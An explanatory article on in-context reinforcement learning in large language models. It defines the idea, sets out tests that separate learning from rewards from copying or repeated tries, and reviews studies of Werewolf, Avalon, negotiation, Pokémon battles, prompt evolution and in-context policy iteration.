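# In-context reinforcement learning in large language models: evidence from games and planning

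## What it means to learn from reward in the prompt

In-context reinforcement learning (ICRL) means improving a model's behaviour through rewards or outcomes placed in its prompt, without changing its weights. The model, usually a large language model, attempts a task, and a game or a checking program returns a score. The attempt and its score go into the prompt for the next attempt, and later attempts are often better. Researchers disagree about whether the model improves because of the scores, because it imitates its earlier attempts, or simply because it gets more tries at something it could already do.

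### A model that keeps nothing between calls

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and don't change in ordinary use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the trained model as a memory-less function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p, returns an answer a and keeps nothing for the next call. A chatbot appears to remember a conversation only because the software around it includes the earlier messages in each new prompt.

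A model's context is the text it receives before it answers, and the context window is the maximum length of that text. A few dozen attempts at a long task can fill the window, and someone must then choose what to remove.

The context can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put demonstrations of a task into the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-3. For example, a prompt might contain several English sentences with their French translations, followed by an English sentence for the model to translate. They typically used between 10 and 100 demonstrations and never adjusted the weights. They called this in-context learning (ICL). Broadly, ICL is any change in a model's behaviour caused by examples or information in its prompt, so it includes ICRL. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the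 demonstrations or only recognises one from its training, and the same uncertainty applies to learning from rewards.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the learner acts, receives a score for how well it did, and has to discover what would have done better. It isn't shown the right answers, as it would be if it were learning from demonstrations.

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At step t the situation is a state, S_t, and the learner takes an action, A_t. The environment returns a reward, R_{t+1}, and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The policy π is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state:

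A_t ~ π(· | S_t),

where "~" means "drawn from". An episode is one complete attempt from start to end, such as one game. The trajectory is the record of what the learner saw and did in it: S_0, A_0, S_1, A_1 and so on. The learner's aim is a policy with a high expected total reward,

J(π) = E[R_1 + R_2 + … + R_T],

where T is the last step. Many versions also give less weight to rewards that arrive later.

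Reinforcement learning has two recurring difficulties. The first is credit assignment, which means working out which actions led to a reward. For example, a player who wins after forty moves may receive a single reward, with no indication of which moves were responsible. The second is balancing exploration, which means trying actions whose value is uncertain, with exploitation, which means repeating the action that has done best so far. Bandit problems, in which every episode is a single choice, largely avoid credit assignment but still require this balance.

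Ordinary reinforcement learning stores what it learns in a policy's weights, written θ. As *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) describes, the action at time t comes from a policy with weights θ_t. The algorithm then uses what happened to compute θ_{t+1}, the weights used to choose the next action.

### Changing the context instead of the weights

ICRL holds θ still and gives the policy a second input. In the notation of Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*,

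A_t ~ π_θ(· | S_t, C_t),

where C_t is the context. The θ has lost its time index because it never changes, so anything the model gains from experience has to reach it through C_t.

For a language model that attempts the same task again and again, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, write the context at episode t as

C_t = (φ(τ_1, r_1), φ(τ_2, r_2), …, φ(τ_{t−1}, r_{t−1})).

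Here t counts episodes, τ_i is the trajectory of episode i, r_i is its reward, and φ is the procedure that turns each trajectory and its reward into text. The context contains no experience before the first episode. After each episode, the surrounding software appends the trajectory and reward to the context, and the model tries again. The policy, meaning the model together with its prompt, changes as experience is added, even though the weights stay the same.

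What counts as an action varies from task to task. When a model writes programs, Kwon and colleagues treat a whole program as one action and the share of automatic tests it passes as the reward, so an episode lasts one step. In a text-based game, each command is an action, and an episode has many. Song and colleagues even treat every token as an action.

Past episodes are not part of the state. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) explain that the state is the current input, while earlier episodes serve to improve the policy, as they would in conventional training. A model that reads the moves so far in a chess game and chooses a sensible next move is only responding to the state. If it plays the next game better because of how the last one ended, that may be in-context reinforcement learning (ICRL).

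Moeini and colleagues call the rise in performance with more task-related context "in-context improvement". They reserve "in-context reinforcement learning" for the hypothesis that the network causes this improvement by running some reinforcement learning algorithm on the context in its single pass from input to output. This is a much stronger claim than that performance improves. The behavioural definition at the start of this section does not specify what happens inside the network, but it requires the rewards or outcomes to cause the improvement. If the same improvement would have occurred without them, it is some other kind of in-context learning.

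### Raw attempts, written lessons and special training

The simplest form is direct ICRL, in which the prompt holds the raw past attempts and their rewards, with no summary or reflection. The procedure φ only fills in a template, with the word "Trajectory" before each attempt and "Reward" before its number. Direct ICRL uses a limited context window poorly, since long transcripts take up room. But it is useful for experiments because a researcher can change one reward in the prompt without changing any other text.

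In other systems, φ turns attempts into general rules or into reflections, which the model writes about earlier attempts and which go into the prompt for later ones. After a failed search for a spatula, the next prompt might include advice to look in the drawers first. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reflexion* that such text can identify the action that went wrong, which a score alone cannot. But it also makes it harder to tell what caused an improvement, because the model may have diagnosed the failure from the transcript and its general knowledge, using the score only to tell that it had failed. The diagnosis also goes into the next prompt whether or not it is correct.

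A third group of systems consists of networks trained specifically to learn from a history of actions and rewards. After training, their weights stay fixed while they face new tasks, so from the outside this can look just like direct ICRL. But these networks were rewarded for learning or trained to imitate it, whereas a general-purpose language model relies on whatever ability its other training happened to produce.

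This specially trained form is the oldest and goes back to meta-reinforcement learning, in which one learning process produces another. In *RL²* (November 2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, on many related tasks. The network received its own past actions and rewards as input and kept its internal state from one episode of a task to the next. A slow algorithm set the weights, and the fast learning on a new task had to take place in the network's activity. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, published the same month, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues proposed a very similar method and tested it with the weights frozen.

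Moeini and colleagues credit the name "in-context reinforcement learning" to Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), who, in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a network to continue the learning records of other algorithms. Some papers use the name for methods outside the definition used here. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, applies "ICRL" to a training method that begins with demonstrations in the prompt and removes them as the weights change.

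### A choice between two actions

Suppose a model has to choose between two arbitrary labels, A and B, and its prompt lists three earlier choices with their rewards: A gave 0, A gave 0, and B gave 1. If the model picks B, it may have followed the reward, but copying the latest action would also lead it to pick B.

Now swap the rewards and leave the actions in place, so that A gave 1, A gave 1, B gave 0.

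| How the model chooses | Original rewards | Swapped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the higher reward | B | A |
| Copies the latest action | B | B |
| Copies the most frequent action | A | A |

Neither history is enough on its own to identify the model that follows reward. With the original rewards, it picks B, the same action as the model that copies the latest action, and with the swapped rewards it picks A, the same action as the model that copies the most frequent one. Of the three models, only the one that follows reward changes from B to A when the rewards are swapped.

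Real models are rarely so pure, and the same reasoning works for mixtures. Let a model follow the reward with probability w. The rest of the time it uses some rule that ignores rewards and picks B with probability q. Then

P(B | original) = w + (1 − w)q,

P(B | swapped) = (1 − w)q,

and the difference between the two is w. The q has dropped out, so the experimenter need not know what sort of copying is going on, or whether the model just likes the letter B. With w = 0.1 and q = 0.9, the model picks B 91% of the time under the original rewards, which looks like excellent learning. Under the swapped rewards it still picks B 81% of the time.

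Exploration complicates this test. After the swap, B has failed only once, so a good learner with a hundred choices ahead of it might well try B again. It would then pick B under both histories, as a copier would. The swap therefore separates learners from copiers most clearly when the model is told that only one choice remains, or when the experimenter watches a run of choices.

### Four tests

Experiments on ICRL need comparisons that do the work of the swap in tasks far messier than this one.

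The simplest way to test whether earlier attempts help a model is a no-memory control, in which the same model makes the same number of attempts at the same task without any earlier attempts in its context. If it scores as well, the history contributed nothing. If it scores worse, the history helped, but this control cannot show whether the model learned from the rewards or only imitated the form of earlier answers.

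Best-of-N is a baseline that makes N independent attempts without learning and keeps the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A model that solves a task with probability p = 0.2 on each independent attempt has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in N = 10 attempts, even if it never improves. A rise in the best score so far is therefore not evidence of learning. Learning would raise the score of the current attempt, which Song and colleagues plot separately from the best score. Best-of-N uses the reward only to select among finished attempts, so a method that beats it under equal conditions must have improved the attempts themselves.

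Removing or falsifying the reward extends the swap to larger tasks. Wang and colleagues used a version of this test in 2016, when they removed the reward input to their network and left its other inputs unchanged. Kwon and colleagues compare true rewards with random rewards, no rewards, and flipped rewards, which replace r with r_max − r + r_min. On a scale from 0 to 1, flipping changes a score of 0.9 to 0.1.

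Deleting the reward tests whether the model needs one, while flipping it tests whether its value affects the model's behavior. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026), a study of models of sequential choice, treats deletion, a constant reward, a placeholder and substituted rewards as separate operations. It also cautions that editing a recorded history differs from changing a system's rewards while it acts. With live changes, a false reward can alter the next attempt, which then enters the context, so after a few episodes the histories differ in much more than their rewards. Deleting the reward can also hide very little, because other text may reveal it. For example, a game transcript that ends by announcing that the village has won still reveals the outcome without the line "Reward: 1".

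Even a careful flip can give a misleading result when the model has a strong prior, meaning a tendency or assumption it acquired in training. If A and B are changed to "brake" and "accelerate" at a red light, a model may well ignore a reward for accelerating. We would learn little from this about whether it can follow rewards when it has no such prior. The opposite error is to attribute a skill to the rewards when the model already had it from training. The remaining test therefore uses tasks whose answers the model could not have learned in training. Monea and colleagues replace meaningful category names with labels such as "label5", and Laskin and colleagues hide a goal in a room where only the reward reveals its position.

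Tasks can be more or less new to a model, though. Moeini and colleagues report a hypothesis that the early specially trained networks identified which training task a new one resembled and then acted as if it were that task. This is harder with a game invented after a model's training ended, but the game may still have cards, turns and opponents who bluff, all of which will have appeared in the model's training data.

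## Werewolf and other hidden-role games

In a hidden-role game, players receive secret identities and have to work out from conversation who is on their side. Werewolf, a well-known example, became an early test in 2023 of whether a language model plays better when its prompt draws on the results of finished games. It is hard to show that those results caused an improvement, because a player makes many statements and votes in each game but receives only a single win or loss, which also depends on what everyone else does.

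### The seven-player game

In *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a version of Werewolf with two werewolves, two ordinary villagers, a seer, a guard and a witch. The seer, guard and witch side with the villagers. Each night the werewolves choose someone to kill, the guard can protect one player, and the seer learns one player's role. The witch has one antidote and one poison for the whole game. By day the survivors talk and then vote to eliminate a suspect. The village side wins if it eliminates both werewolves while at least one ordinary villager is alive, and the werewolves win if they eliminate the villagers first.

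The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 played all seven parts, with a separate prompt for each player. Each prompt contained the rules, some basic advice from the researchers, the 15 most recent messages and a selection of older ones. It also contained a situation summary, which the model wrote after answering several questions about the game so far. Xu and colleagues call this summary a "reflection", but "situation summary" is clearer here because it concerns the game in progress.

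### How finished games became advice

After each game, the software stored an entry for every player and every day. An entry consisted of the player's situation summary, what the player then said, and a score:

s = 1,000 − T if the player's side won,

s = T if it lost,

where T is the length of the game in days. Xu and colleagues wanted to encourage players to win quickly or, failing that, to lose slowly. In practice the score is a win or a loss with a small tie-breaker attached. In any game shorter than ten days, every winner scores above 990 and every loser below 10.

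The scoring also involves no credit assignment, since a player's score is the same for every day of the game and for everyone on the same side. If the seer exposes a werewolf on the first day, the witch poisons an innocent villager on the second night, and the village still wins on day four, both players' entries score 996.

In a new game, the software looks for stored situations that resemble the current one. A small separate network turns each situation's summary into a vector, and the software keeps up to 50 entries whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.85 with that of the current summary. From these, it takes the lowest-scored statement and the statements near the median, rather than the highest-scored ones, and asks GPT-3.5 to compare the "bad experience" with a set that "may consist of good ones". The model's answer goes into the player's prompt as a suggestion. Xu and colleagues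 selected entries this way because they had found in preliminary tests that using everything retrieved could harm play, that the lowest-scored entry was very likely to be bad, and that entries near the median were more likely to be good.

To see how this works, imagine that a guard's summary on day two matches five stored entries:

| Entry | Result for that player | Length of game | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
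| A | Lost | 3 days | 3 |
| B | Lost | 5 days | 5 |
| C | Won | 5 days | 995 |
| D | Won | 4 days | 996 |
| E | Won | 3 days | 997 |

The statement in entry A becomes the bad example. The median is 995, so the statement in entry C is one of the possibly good examples. If the player in entry C had instead lost after six days, the scores would be 3, 5, 6, 996 and 997. The median would drop to 6, and the model would receive a statement from a lost game as possibly good. Because the scores cluster at two extremes, this happens whenever more than half of the retrieved entries come from losing players. A side that usually loses will therefore tend to get its supposedly good examples from games it lost.

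The suggestions could be fairly uninformative. In Xu and colleagues' example, the advice is "to vote to kill someone based on your observation and analysis", which a player already knows from the rules.

This design differs from direct ICRL in two ways. First, GPT-3.5 never received a score. Code outside the model used the scores to sort past statements, and the model received the sorted text with a hint about which was which. Outcomes could influence play only by changing which statements the model compared. Second, Xu and colleagues collected the pools beforehand, in games without suggestions, and then tested how well the village side played with them. The experiment therefore had no loop in which better play produced better experience, which in turn improved play.

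### What fifty games can show

Xu and colleagues built pools from 10, 20, 30 and 40 games and gave them to the village side only. They played 50 test games with each pool and compared the results with games in which nobody had a pool. They show the win rates only in charts.

| Games in the pool | Village win rate, against no pool | Length of game, against no pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Notably higher | Longer |
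| 20 | Notably higher | Longer |
| 30 | Little changed | Clearly longer |
| 40 | Slightly higher | Shorter |

The researchers counted longer games as a good sign, reasoning that a weak side that survives longer is playing better. They acknowledged that the win rate showed no clear trend as experience accumulated, and suspected that their simple prompts and rough scores gave the model too little to learn from.

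There is a more basic problem, which is that 50 games are very few. If a side's true win rate is p, the standard error of the win rate measured over n games is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If the village's true win rate is 50%, the win rate measured over 50 games has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 10 points, so a pool would have to raise the village's measured win rate by roughly 20 points to pass the usual 5% significance test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 50% to 60%, an experimenter would need nearly 400 games with the pool and the same number without it.

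The results from the four pools also aren't independent, because Xu and colleagues compared them all with the same baseline. If the village lost more often than usual by chance in the baseline games, every pool would look helpful. The gains with the 10- and 20-game pools may be real, and so may the lack of a trend, but 50 games played with each pool are too few to establish either.

A later test of the same score was also inconclusive. In *WereWolf-Plus*, Xia, Song and colleagues (2025) dropped the median rule and retrieved the highest-scored experiences among similar ones, using them only when players voted. They tested the model Doubao on the village side of a twelve-player game. With the experience pool, its rate of successful votes rose from 0.37 to 0.42 against werewolves run by DeepSeek-V3 but fell from 0.91 to 0.65 against those run by GPT-4o-mini. With only 10 games per setting, neither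 change deserves much weight, although Xia and colleagues describe the pool as a noticeable improvement.

The Werewolf study is now mainly of historical interest. It established a way of building such systems that other researchers adopted, but it used a model that is now many generations old and never tested whether the outcomes mattered. The experimenters could easily have tested this by shuffling the scores among the stored entries, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the suggestions still helped.

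### Opponents who change

Xu and colleagues gave the werewolves in this experiment no pool because they wanted an opponent of constant strength. But when they counted acts of camouflage, such as a werewolf claiming to be a villager, they found that the werewolves' behaviour had changed too. They concluded that the werewolves' ability might not have been constant, and that this could explain the uneven results.

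The werewolves used the same model and instructions throughout and carried nothing from one game to the next. They behaved differently because the villagers said different things to them. In reinforcement learning terms, they met different states but kept the same policy, so the evidence doesn't quite support the claim that they were learning. They can still serve as a benchmark, just as a chess program with fixed code can, even though its moves change with its opponent.

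The problem becomes more serious when opponents learn too. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) treats this as the key challenge of learning among other agents, because what an agent needs to learn changes as the others adapt their strategies. A bluff that worked in the last ten games may fail in the next because opponents have learned to recognize it.

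Adapting opponents also make progress hard to measure. Write W(π_V, π_W) for the village's win rate when the village follows policy π_V and the werewolves follow π_W. If only the village learns, and its new policy is π′_V, the gain is

W(π′_V, π_W) − W(π_V, π_W).

If the werewolves learn as well, the experimenter observes

W(π′_V, π′_W) − W(π_V, π_W),

which can be zero even when both sides play far better than before. Two beginners who practise chess only against each other may each still win half their games a year later. To see the improvement, someone has to bring in an opponent who hasn't been practising.

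### Memory across games of Avalon

Avalon is a hidden-role game in which a good majority tries to complete missions and an evil minority tries to sabotage them. Players debate and vote on who goes on each mission. The good side needs three successful missions, but evil can still win after that by identifying Merlin, a good player who knows who the evil players are.

In *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation*, Lan, Hu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite its strategy for each role after reading the history of past games, and also summarise other players' strategies. The opponents were agents adapted from the Werewolf study. GPT-3.5 agents won 9 of 10 games on the good side and all 10 on the evil side. Without the strategy learning, they won 5 of 10 as good and 6 of 10 as evil.

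Ten games per side is a tiny sample, but the results on both sides favoured learning. Combined, the players won 19 of 20 games with learning and 11 of 20 without, and if the games were independent, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. This is better evidence than the Werewolf charts provide that something carried over from past games can help. It is less clear what carried over, because the histories contained everything the players had said and done, and Lan and colleagues did not try hiding or changing the game results. Removing a module that analysed only the current game, with no learning across games, lowered the win rate almost as much, to 60% on both sides.

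In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) ran a much larger experiment with GPT-5.1, consisting of 188 games of Avalon, most of them with memory. After each game, the software revealed all the roles, and each player wrote an assessment of its own play and a remark about everyone else. In later games, each player received its last three self-assessments and its accumulated remarks about the others. The players received no numerical reward, but they were asked to note what they had done well and what they could improve.

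The same five players developed reputations over 50 games together. In their remarks, they called one player, Bob, "straightforward" 27 times when he had been good and never when he had been evil. Ellawela also counted 105 references to past games in the players' discussions. Ellawela then ranked the players by how many positive words others had used about them in the first 20 games. In the remaining games, the top two received 45.6% more places on missions than the bottom two (150 against 103). The gap was 38% when cases of players choosing themselves were excluded.

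These figures have no comparison group. The names stayed the same throughout, so if GPT-5.1 tends to pick Alice before Eve, that could produce both the kind words and the invitations. Even if reputation did cause the invitations, trusting someone because of past games isn't always wise. Roles were random in every game, so Bob's role last time gives no information about whether Bob is evil now, though how Bob plays might. In game 35, one player warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap".

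Ellawela ran a matched comparison of games with and without memory, playing ten games for each number of players in each condition. The results are in an appendix.

| Players | Evil wins with memory | Evil wins without memory |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 8 |
| 8 | 10 | 9 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 40 of 60 | 48 of 60 |

Evil won 67% of games with memory and 80% without. The 13-point difference has a standard error of about 8, so it might be chance. If it is real, memory may help good players more, since they have to work out who is on which side, while most evil players already know. But the good side would also win more often if memory made evil players worse, for instance by leading them to make elaborate plans. Because every player had memory, these games show that players played differently with it but can't show that it made them better. To test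 that, one could give memory to only one side and see whether that side wins more often.

### Advice that ignores the result

Negotiation is simpler than Avalon and allowed a cleaner experiment. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023) had two models bargain over a balloon. The seller always opened at $20 and the buyer at $10. After each round, another copy of the model being improved acted as a critic, reading the dialogue and writing three suggestions. The player then tried again with the earlier dialogues and the suggestions in its prompt. Its rival was always GPT-3.5, whose history was cleared before each round so that it could not learn from earlier ones.

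Prices improved after feedback. But Fu and colleagues also tried replacing the critic's advice with three suggestions drawn at random from a list of ten that they had written in advance. The random suggestions had no connection to the round just played. These are the average prices that sellers obtained over 500 games:

| Seller | Before advice | After random stock advice | After the critic's advice |
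|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $16.26 | $16.83 | $17.03 |
| Claude-instant-v1.0 | $14.74 | $16.33 | $15.98 |
| Claude-v1.3 | $15.40 | $16.89 | $16.98 |

With advice from a critic that had read the game, GPT-3.5 gained 20 cents more than with random advice and Claude-v1.3 gained 9 cents more, but Claude-instant did better with random advice. Fu and colleagues ran this comparison to show that a model's feedback can match a human's. The results also suggest that most of the gain comes from receiving any sensible bargaining advice, and little from learning what went wrong.

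In the published example dialogue, the seller promises to beat the previous price of $16. A model told to ask for more may well get more without having learned anything about bargaining, and it may also lose the sale. Over five rounds, GPT-4 kept improving its price, but sellers in general reached fewer deals as their prices rose. Suppose, using invented deal rates, that a seller goes from an average of $16 with deals in 90% of games to $18 with deals in 70%. The average price of completed deals rises, but the average takings per game fall from $14.40 to $12.60. Whether the seller has improved depends on whether the reward is the price per deal or the takings per game.

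Werewolf players can also benefit from advice that isn't based on the results of past games. In *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents*, Nakamori, Huang and Cheng (2025) let players switch between a supportive strategy and an aggressive one. The researchers wrote both the strategies and the criteria for switching, such as choosing the supportive strategy when other players are suspicious, and the system doesn't use outcomes of past games. Werewolves run by GPT-4o-mini won 60% of 30 games with these criteria and explicit guesses about everyone's role, against 40% with neither addition. That difference is larger than many studies of learning from experience report, but it is also more uncertain because each setting had only 30 games.

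Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, report a similar result for the village side. They instructed players to track their beliefs about hidden roles and to plan how each message should affect the others. Without any past games or changes to the weights, Qwen2.5-7B's win rate rose from 24% to 37%, and the other four models gained between 3 and 13 points. So when a Werewolf player improves after receiving a suggestion drawn from old games, the natural comparison is a player who receives an equally long suggestion from another source. A comparison with a player who receives no suggestion can't rule out the most ordinary explanation, which is that suggestions help wherever they come from.

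### Feedback during a Pokémon battle

*PokéLLMon* (Hu, Huang and Liu, 2024) also uses the term "in-context reinforcement learning" (ICRL), but for a rather different kind of game. GPT-4 fights Pokémon battles, in which each player has six creatures and on every turn either attacks or switches to another creature. ICRL here means adding a description of earlier turns to the prompt, covering how much damage an attack did, whether the opponent resisted it, which side moved first, and any other effects.

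Without this feedback, GPT-4 could repeat a useless move. In one battle it kept using a water attack on an opponent whose special ability cancels water damage, and the opponent used the free turns to triple its attack strength. With feedback, GPT-4 tended to change its action after an attack failed. Its win rate against a scripted bot rose from 26% to 36%, with 100 battles in each condition. The standard error of the difference is about 6.5 points, so the rise is only suggestive.

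Trying an attack and abandoning it when it fails is trial and error, but the feedback all comes from the current battle and mostly reveals facts about the current opponent. Nothing carries over to the next battle. By the earlier distinction between state and policy, GPT-4 is largely responding to a better description of the state, so this is weak evidence of ICRL. The other experiments by Hu and colleagues fit this reading. GPT-4's win rate rose from 36% to 55% when they told it which types of creature are strong or weak against which, and to 58% when they also described moves and abilities. Without this information, GPT-4 had to waste turns discovering some of it from feedback.

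PokéLLMon also won 49% of its battles against people on a public ladder, which Hu and colleagues describe as human parity. But *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) points out that the ladder matches players of similar strength, so anyone who isn't well below human level should win about half the time. In *PokéChamp*, Karten, Nguyen and Jin (2025) describe a later system that added a search through possible future moves and beat PokéLLMon in 64% of battles with a much smaller model.

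### Letting results choose the prompt

Other researchers continued to build systems that store lessons from finished games. *Agent-Pro* (2024) describes a system that reflects on past hands of Texas Hold'em and plays better afterwards, and *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) mentions Richelieu, which stores insights from playing Diplomacy against itself. The most informative of these systems is a recent one that uses game results for two separate purposes.

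Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMO*, start with eight candidate prompts for a game. Each prompt plays 50 games against the same model with a default prompt. A rating system then estimates each prompt's skill, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ, and the software ranks the prompts by

S = μ − σ.

Subtracting the uncertainty guards against keeping a prompt that merely won a few lucky games. The software discards the weak prompts and generates replacements. The model also reads some finished games, including their outcomes, and writes lessons for a shared memory bank. Similar lessons are merged, and contradictory ones cancel each other out. The lessons then help shape the next set of prompts. The process runs for five generations, or 2,000 games, with the model's weights fixed.

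Xie and colleagues tested the final prompts against three models that had taken no part in this process, so the standard of comparison stayed fixed. Across five games of negotiation, cards and strategy, GPT-4o-mini's average win rate rose from 25.1% to 49.5%. They repeated the procedure three times and played 50 games per opponent each time. The sample is far larger than in the Werewolf study, and the improvement is not in serious doubt.

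They also switched the parts on and off in three of the games:

| What the system used | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.8% |
| Selection of prompts by results | 27.1% |
| Memory bank of lessons | 34.2% |
| Both | 48.1% |
| Both, plus replay of rare positions | 50.2% |

Selecting prompts by their results is the most direct use of reward here, but alone it added only about 3 points. Lessons alone added 10, and the two together added 24, which suggests that results help sort good lessons from bad ones. This role for outcomes is more convincing than the one in the Werewolf study, because a prompt's rating is based on 50 games, while a stored statement's score is based on only one.

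Some of the detailed results still suggest that MEMO produces general advice. In the card game Briscola, GPT-4o-mini could barely play with the default prompt, winning 0.3% of games. An instruction to reason step by step raised this to 30.4%, and a more elaborate reasoning prompt raised it to 45.1%, slightly above MEMO's 42.7%. Without Briscola, MEMO's average gain is still about 20 points. But its prompts often worked well in games other than the one they were developed on. A prompt developed on SimpleTak, a board game, achieved a 65.0% win rate at a simplified form of poker, compared with 57.2% for a prompt developed on that poker game. At SimpleTak, a prompt from a bargaining game achieved 47.8%, compared with 30.7% for SimpleTak's own. These gaps are noisy because each figure comes from 50 matches. Still, if MEMO were mainly learning what wins at a particular game, prompts developed on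 that game ought to have a clearer advantage.

Adding memory doesn't always improve play, either. *MINDGAMES* (2026), which reports on a contest between game-playing systems, describes one entry whose win rate fell from 25.0% to 16.7% when its builders added a memory and deduction layer. The win rate rose to 45.0% after they trained the model's weights on examples. Another entry, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, played worse when the model kept notes from turn to turn. These results concern small models, and the second entry's notes are about the current game, so they are weak evidence on whether a strong model can use lessons from earlier games.

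### Training the weights instead

Many builders of Werewolf agents moved at least part of the learning out of the prompt. *Beyond What to Say* (2026) traces this shift through two systems, one in which a trained policy chooses among actions that a language model proposes, and another in which a module trained on human games handles the logic. In recent work, Zhang and colleagues go further and train the language model's weights on hidden-role games. Their work is a useful contrast to in-context learning because it shows what a model can learn from wins and losses under much more favourable conditions.

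Training began with the simplest reward, 1 if the player's side won and 0 if it lost, which is the Werewolf study's score without the tie-breaker. One player learned while the others stayed fixed. In Werewolf, the average reward climbed to about 0.88 during training but ended near 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Secret Hitler, in which elections and policies leave a clearer public record, had the highest final reward, around 0.63. So learning from wins and losses was unreliable even when training could change the weights and the opponents couldn't adapt.

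More specific rewards worked better. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for identifying the werewolves from a transcript, its accuracy rose from about 0.46 to 0.65. They then trained all the players on one side together, rewarding them for identifying hidden roles and for moving the group's decisions in a useful direction. In six-player Werewolf, that side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%, even though winning was not the main reward.

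In Avalon, wins and losses alone produced a clear and sustained improvement in only one role, the Assassin, who can win the game for evil at the end by naming Merlin. During training, the Assassin's messages became shorter, and it often just agreed with the others until the final guess. Its reward depended largely on that one decision, which made credit assignment much easier.

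## Planning with predictions made from past play

Records of past play can also help a player predict where each possible move would lead. In *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration*, Brooks, Walls and colleagues (2022) gave a frozen language model its own earlier attempts as examples and had it predict what would follow each available action. Ordinary code then chose the action with the highest predicted reward. The method, In-Context Policy Iteration (ICPI), was published a year before the first Werewolf experiments. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes ICPI as one of the earliest language-model agents derived from a reinforcement learning algorithm.

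### The value of an action

The value of an action is the total reward a player can expect after taking it, given how the player will behave from then on. For a policy π, a state s and an action a,

Q^π(s, a) = E[r_1 + γr_2 + γ²r_3 + …],

where r_1 is the reward for a itself and π chooses every later action. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Policy iteration, a method from 1960, alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation works out Q^π for the current policy. Greedy improvement then replaces the policy with

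π′(s) = argmax_a Q^π(s, a),

which takes the action of highest value in each state. The new policy has new values, so the cycle starts again. As Liu and colleagues explain, a task with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many such policies to go through, so the process reaches an optimal one. But the classical method assumes that the player already knows the rewards and the effects of every action. ICPI has to get both from the language model.

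### Building an imagined future

ICPI stores every step of its past play. When it has to act, it builds a rollout for each available action, meaning an imagined continuation of the game that begins with that action. At each step of a rollout, the software asks the model for four predictions:

1. whether the episode ends here;
2. what the reward is;
3. what the next state is;
4. what the player does next.

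Each question comes with its own examples. To predict the effect of moving left, the model receives only past steps in which the player moved left. The software also repeats rare cases, such as steps that ended an episode, until they are as common in the prompt as other cases. Otherwise a random sample might contain no endings, and the model would predict that the game never ends. For the fourth question, the model receives stretches of recent attempts and continues them in the same manner. The prompts are written in Python, with lines such as "assert state == 5".

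When the model predicts an ending, the code adds up the discounted rewards and uses the total as its estimate of Q. It takes the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random. After the episode, the code adds the real steps to the store. The method takes a lot of computation. With three actions and rollouts of up to eight steps, one move can require 3 × 8 × 4 = 96 predictions.

### A worked example

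The simplest test task, called chain, has eight states in a row, numbered 0 to 7. The player can move left, move right or try for the goal. Trying ends the episode and earns a reward of 1 in state 4 and 0 anywhere else. An episode also ends after eight steps, and γ is 0.8.

Suppose that in recent attempts the player always moved right, except in state 4, where it tried for the goal and won. Attempts that began beyond state 4 earned nothing. The store also holds a few older moves to the left, from 3 to 2 and from 1 to 0. The player is now in state 5.

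| First action | Predicted future | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Reach 4, try for the goal, earn 1 | 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Right | Reach 6, keep moving right, earn nothing | 0 |
| Try for the goal | Episode ends, earn nothing | 0 |

The code picks left, although the player has never moved left from state 5. The model had to infer from the moves 3 → 2 and 1 → 0 that moving left from 5 leads to 4.

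This success also changes later decisions. Until now, moving left from state 6 looked worthless, because the model predicted that the player would reach 5 and go right again, as it always had. Once the store contains an attempt that goes left from 5, and the model imitates it, the predicted sequence from 6 becomes left, left, try, which is worth 0.8² = 0.64. As play improves, the predictions of future play improve too, which makes the next estimates better.

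### Six small tasks

Brooks and colleagues tested ICPI on chain and five other tasks: a version of chain with a random, irrelevant number included in the state, a 3 × 3 maze, catching a falling ball, shooting two descending aliens, and bringing a moving point to rest near the middle of a line. With the largest version of Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, ICPI was the only one of the methods compared that learned good policies on all six tasks. Each result comes from only four runs.

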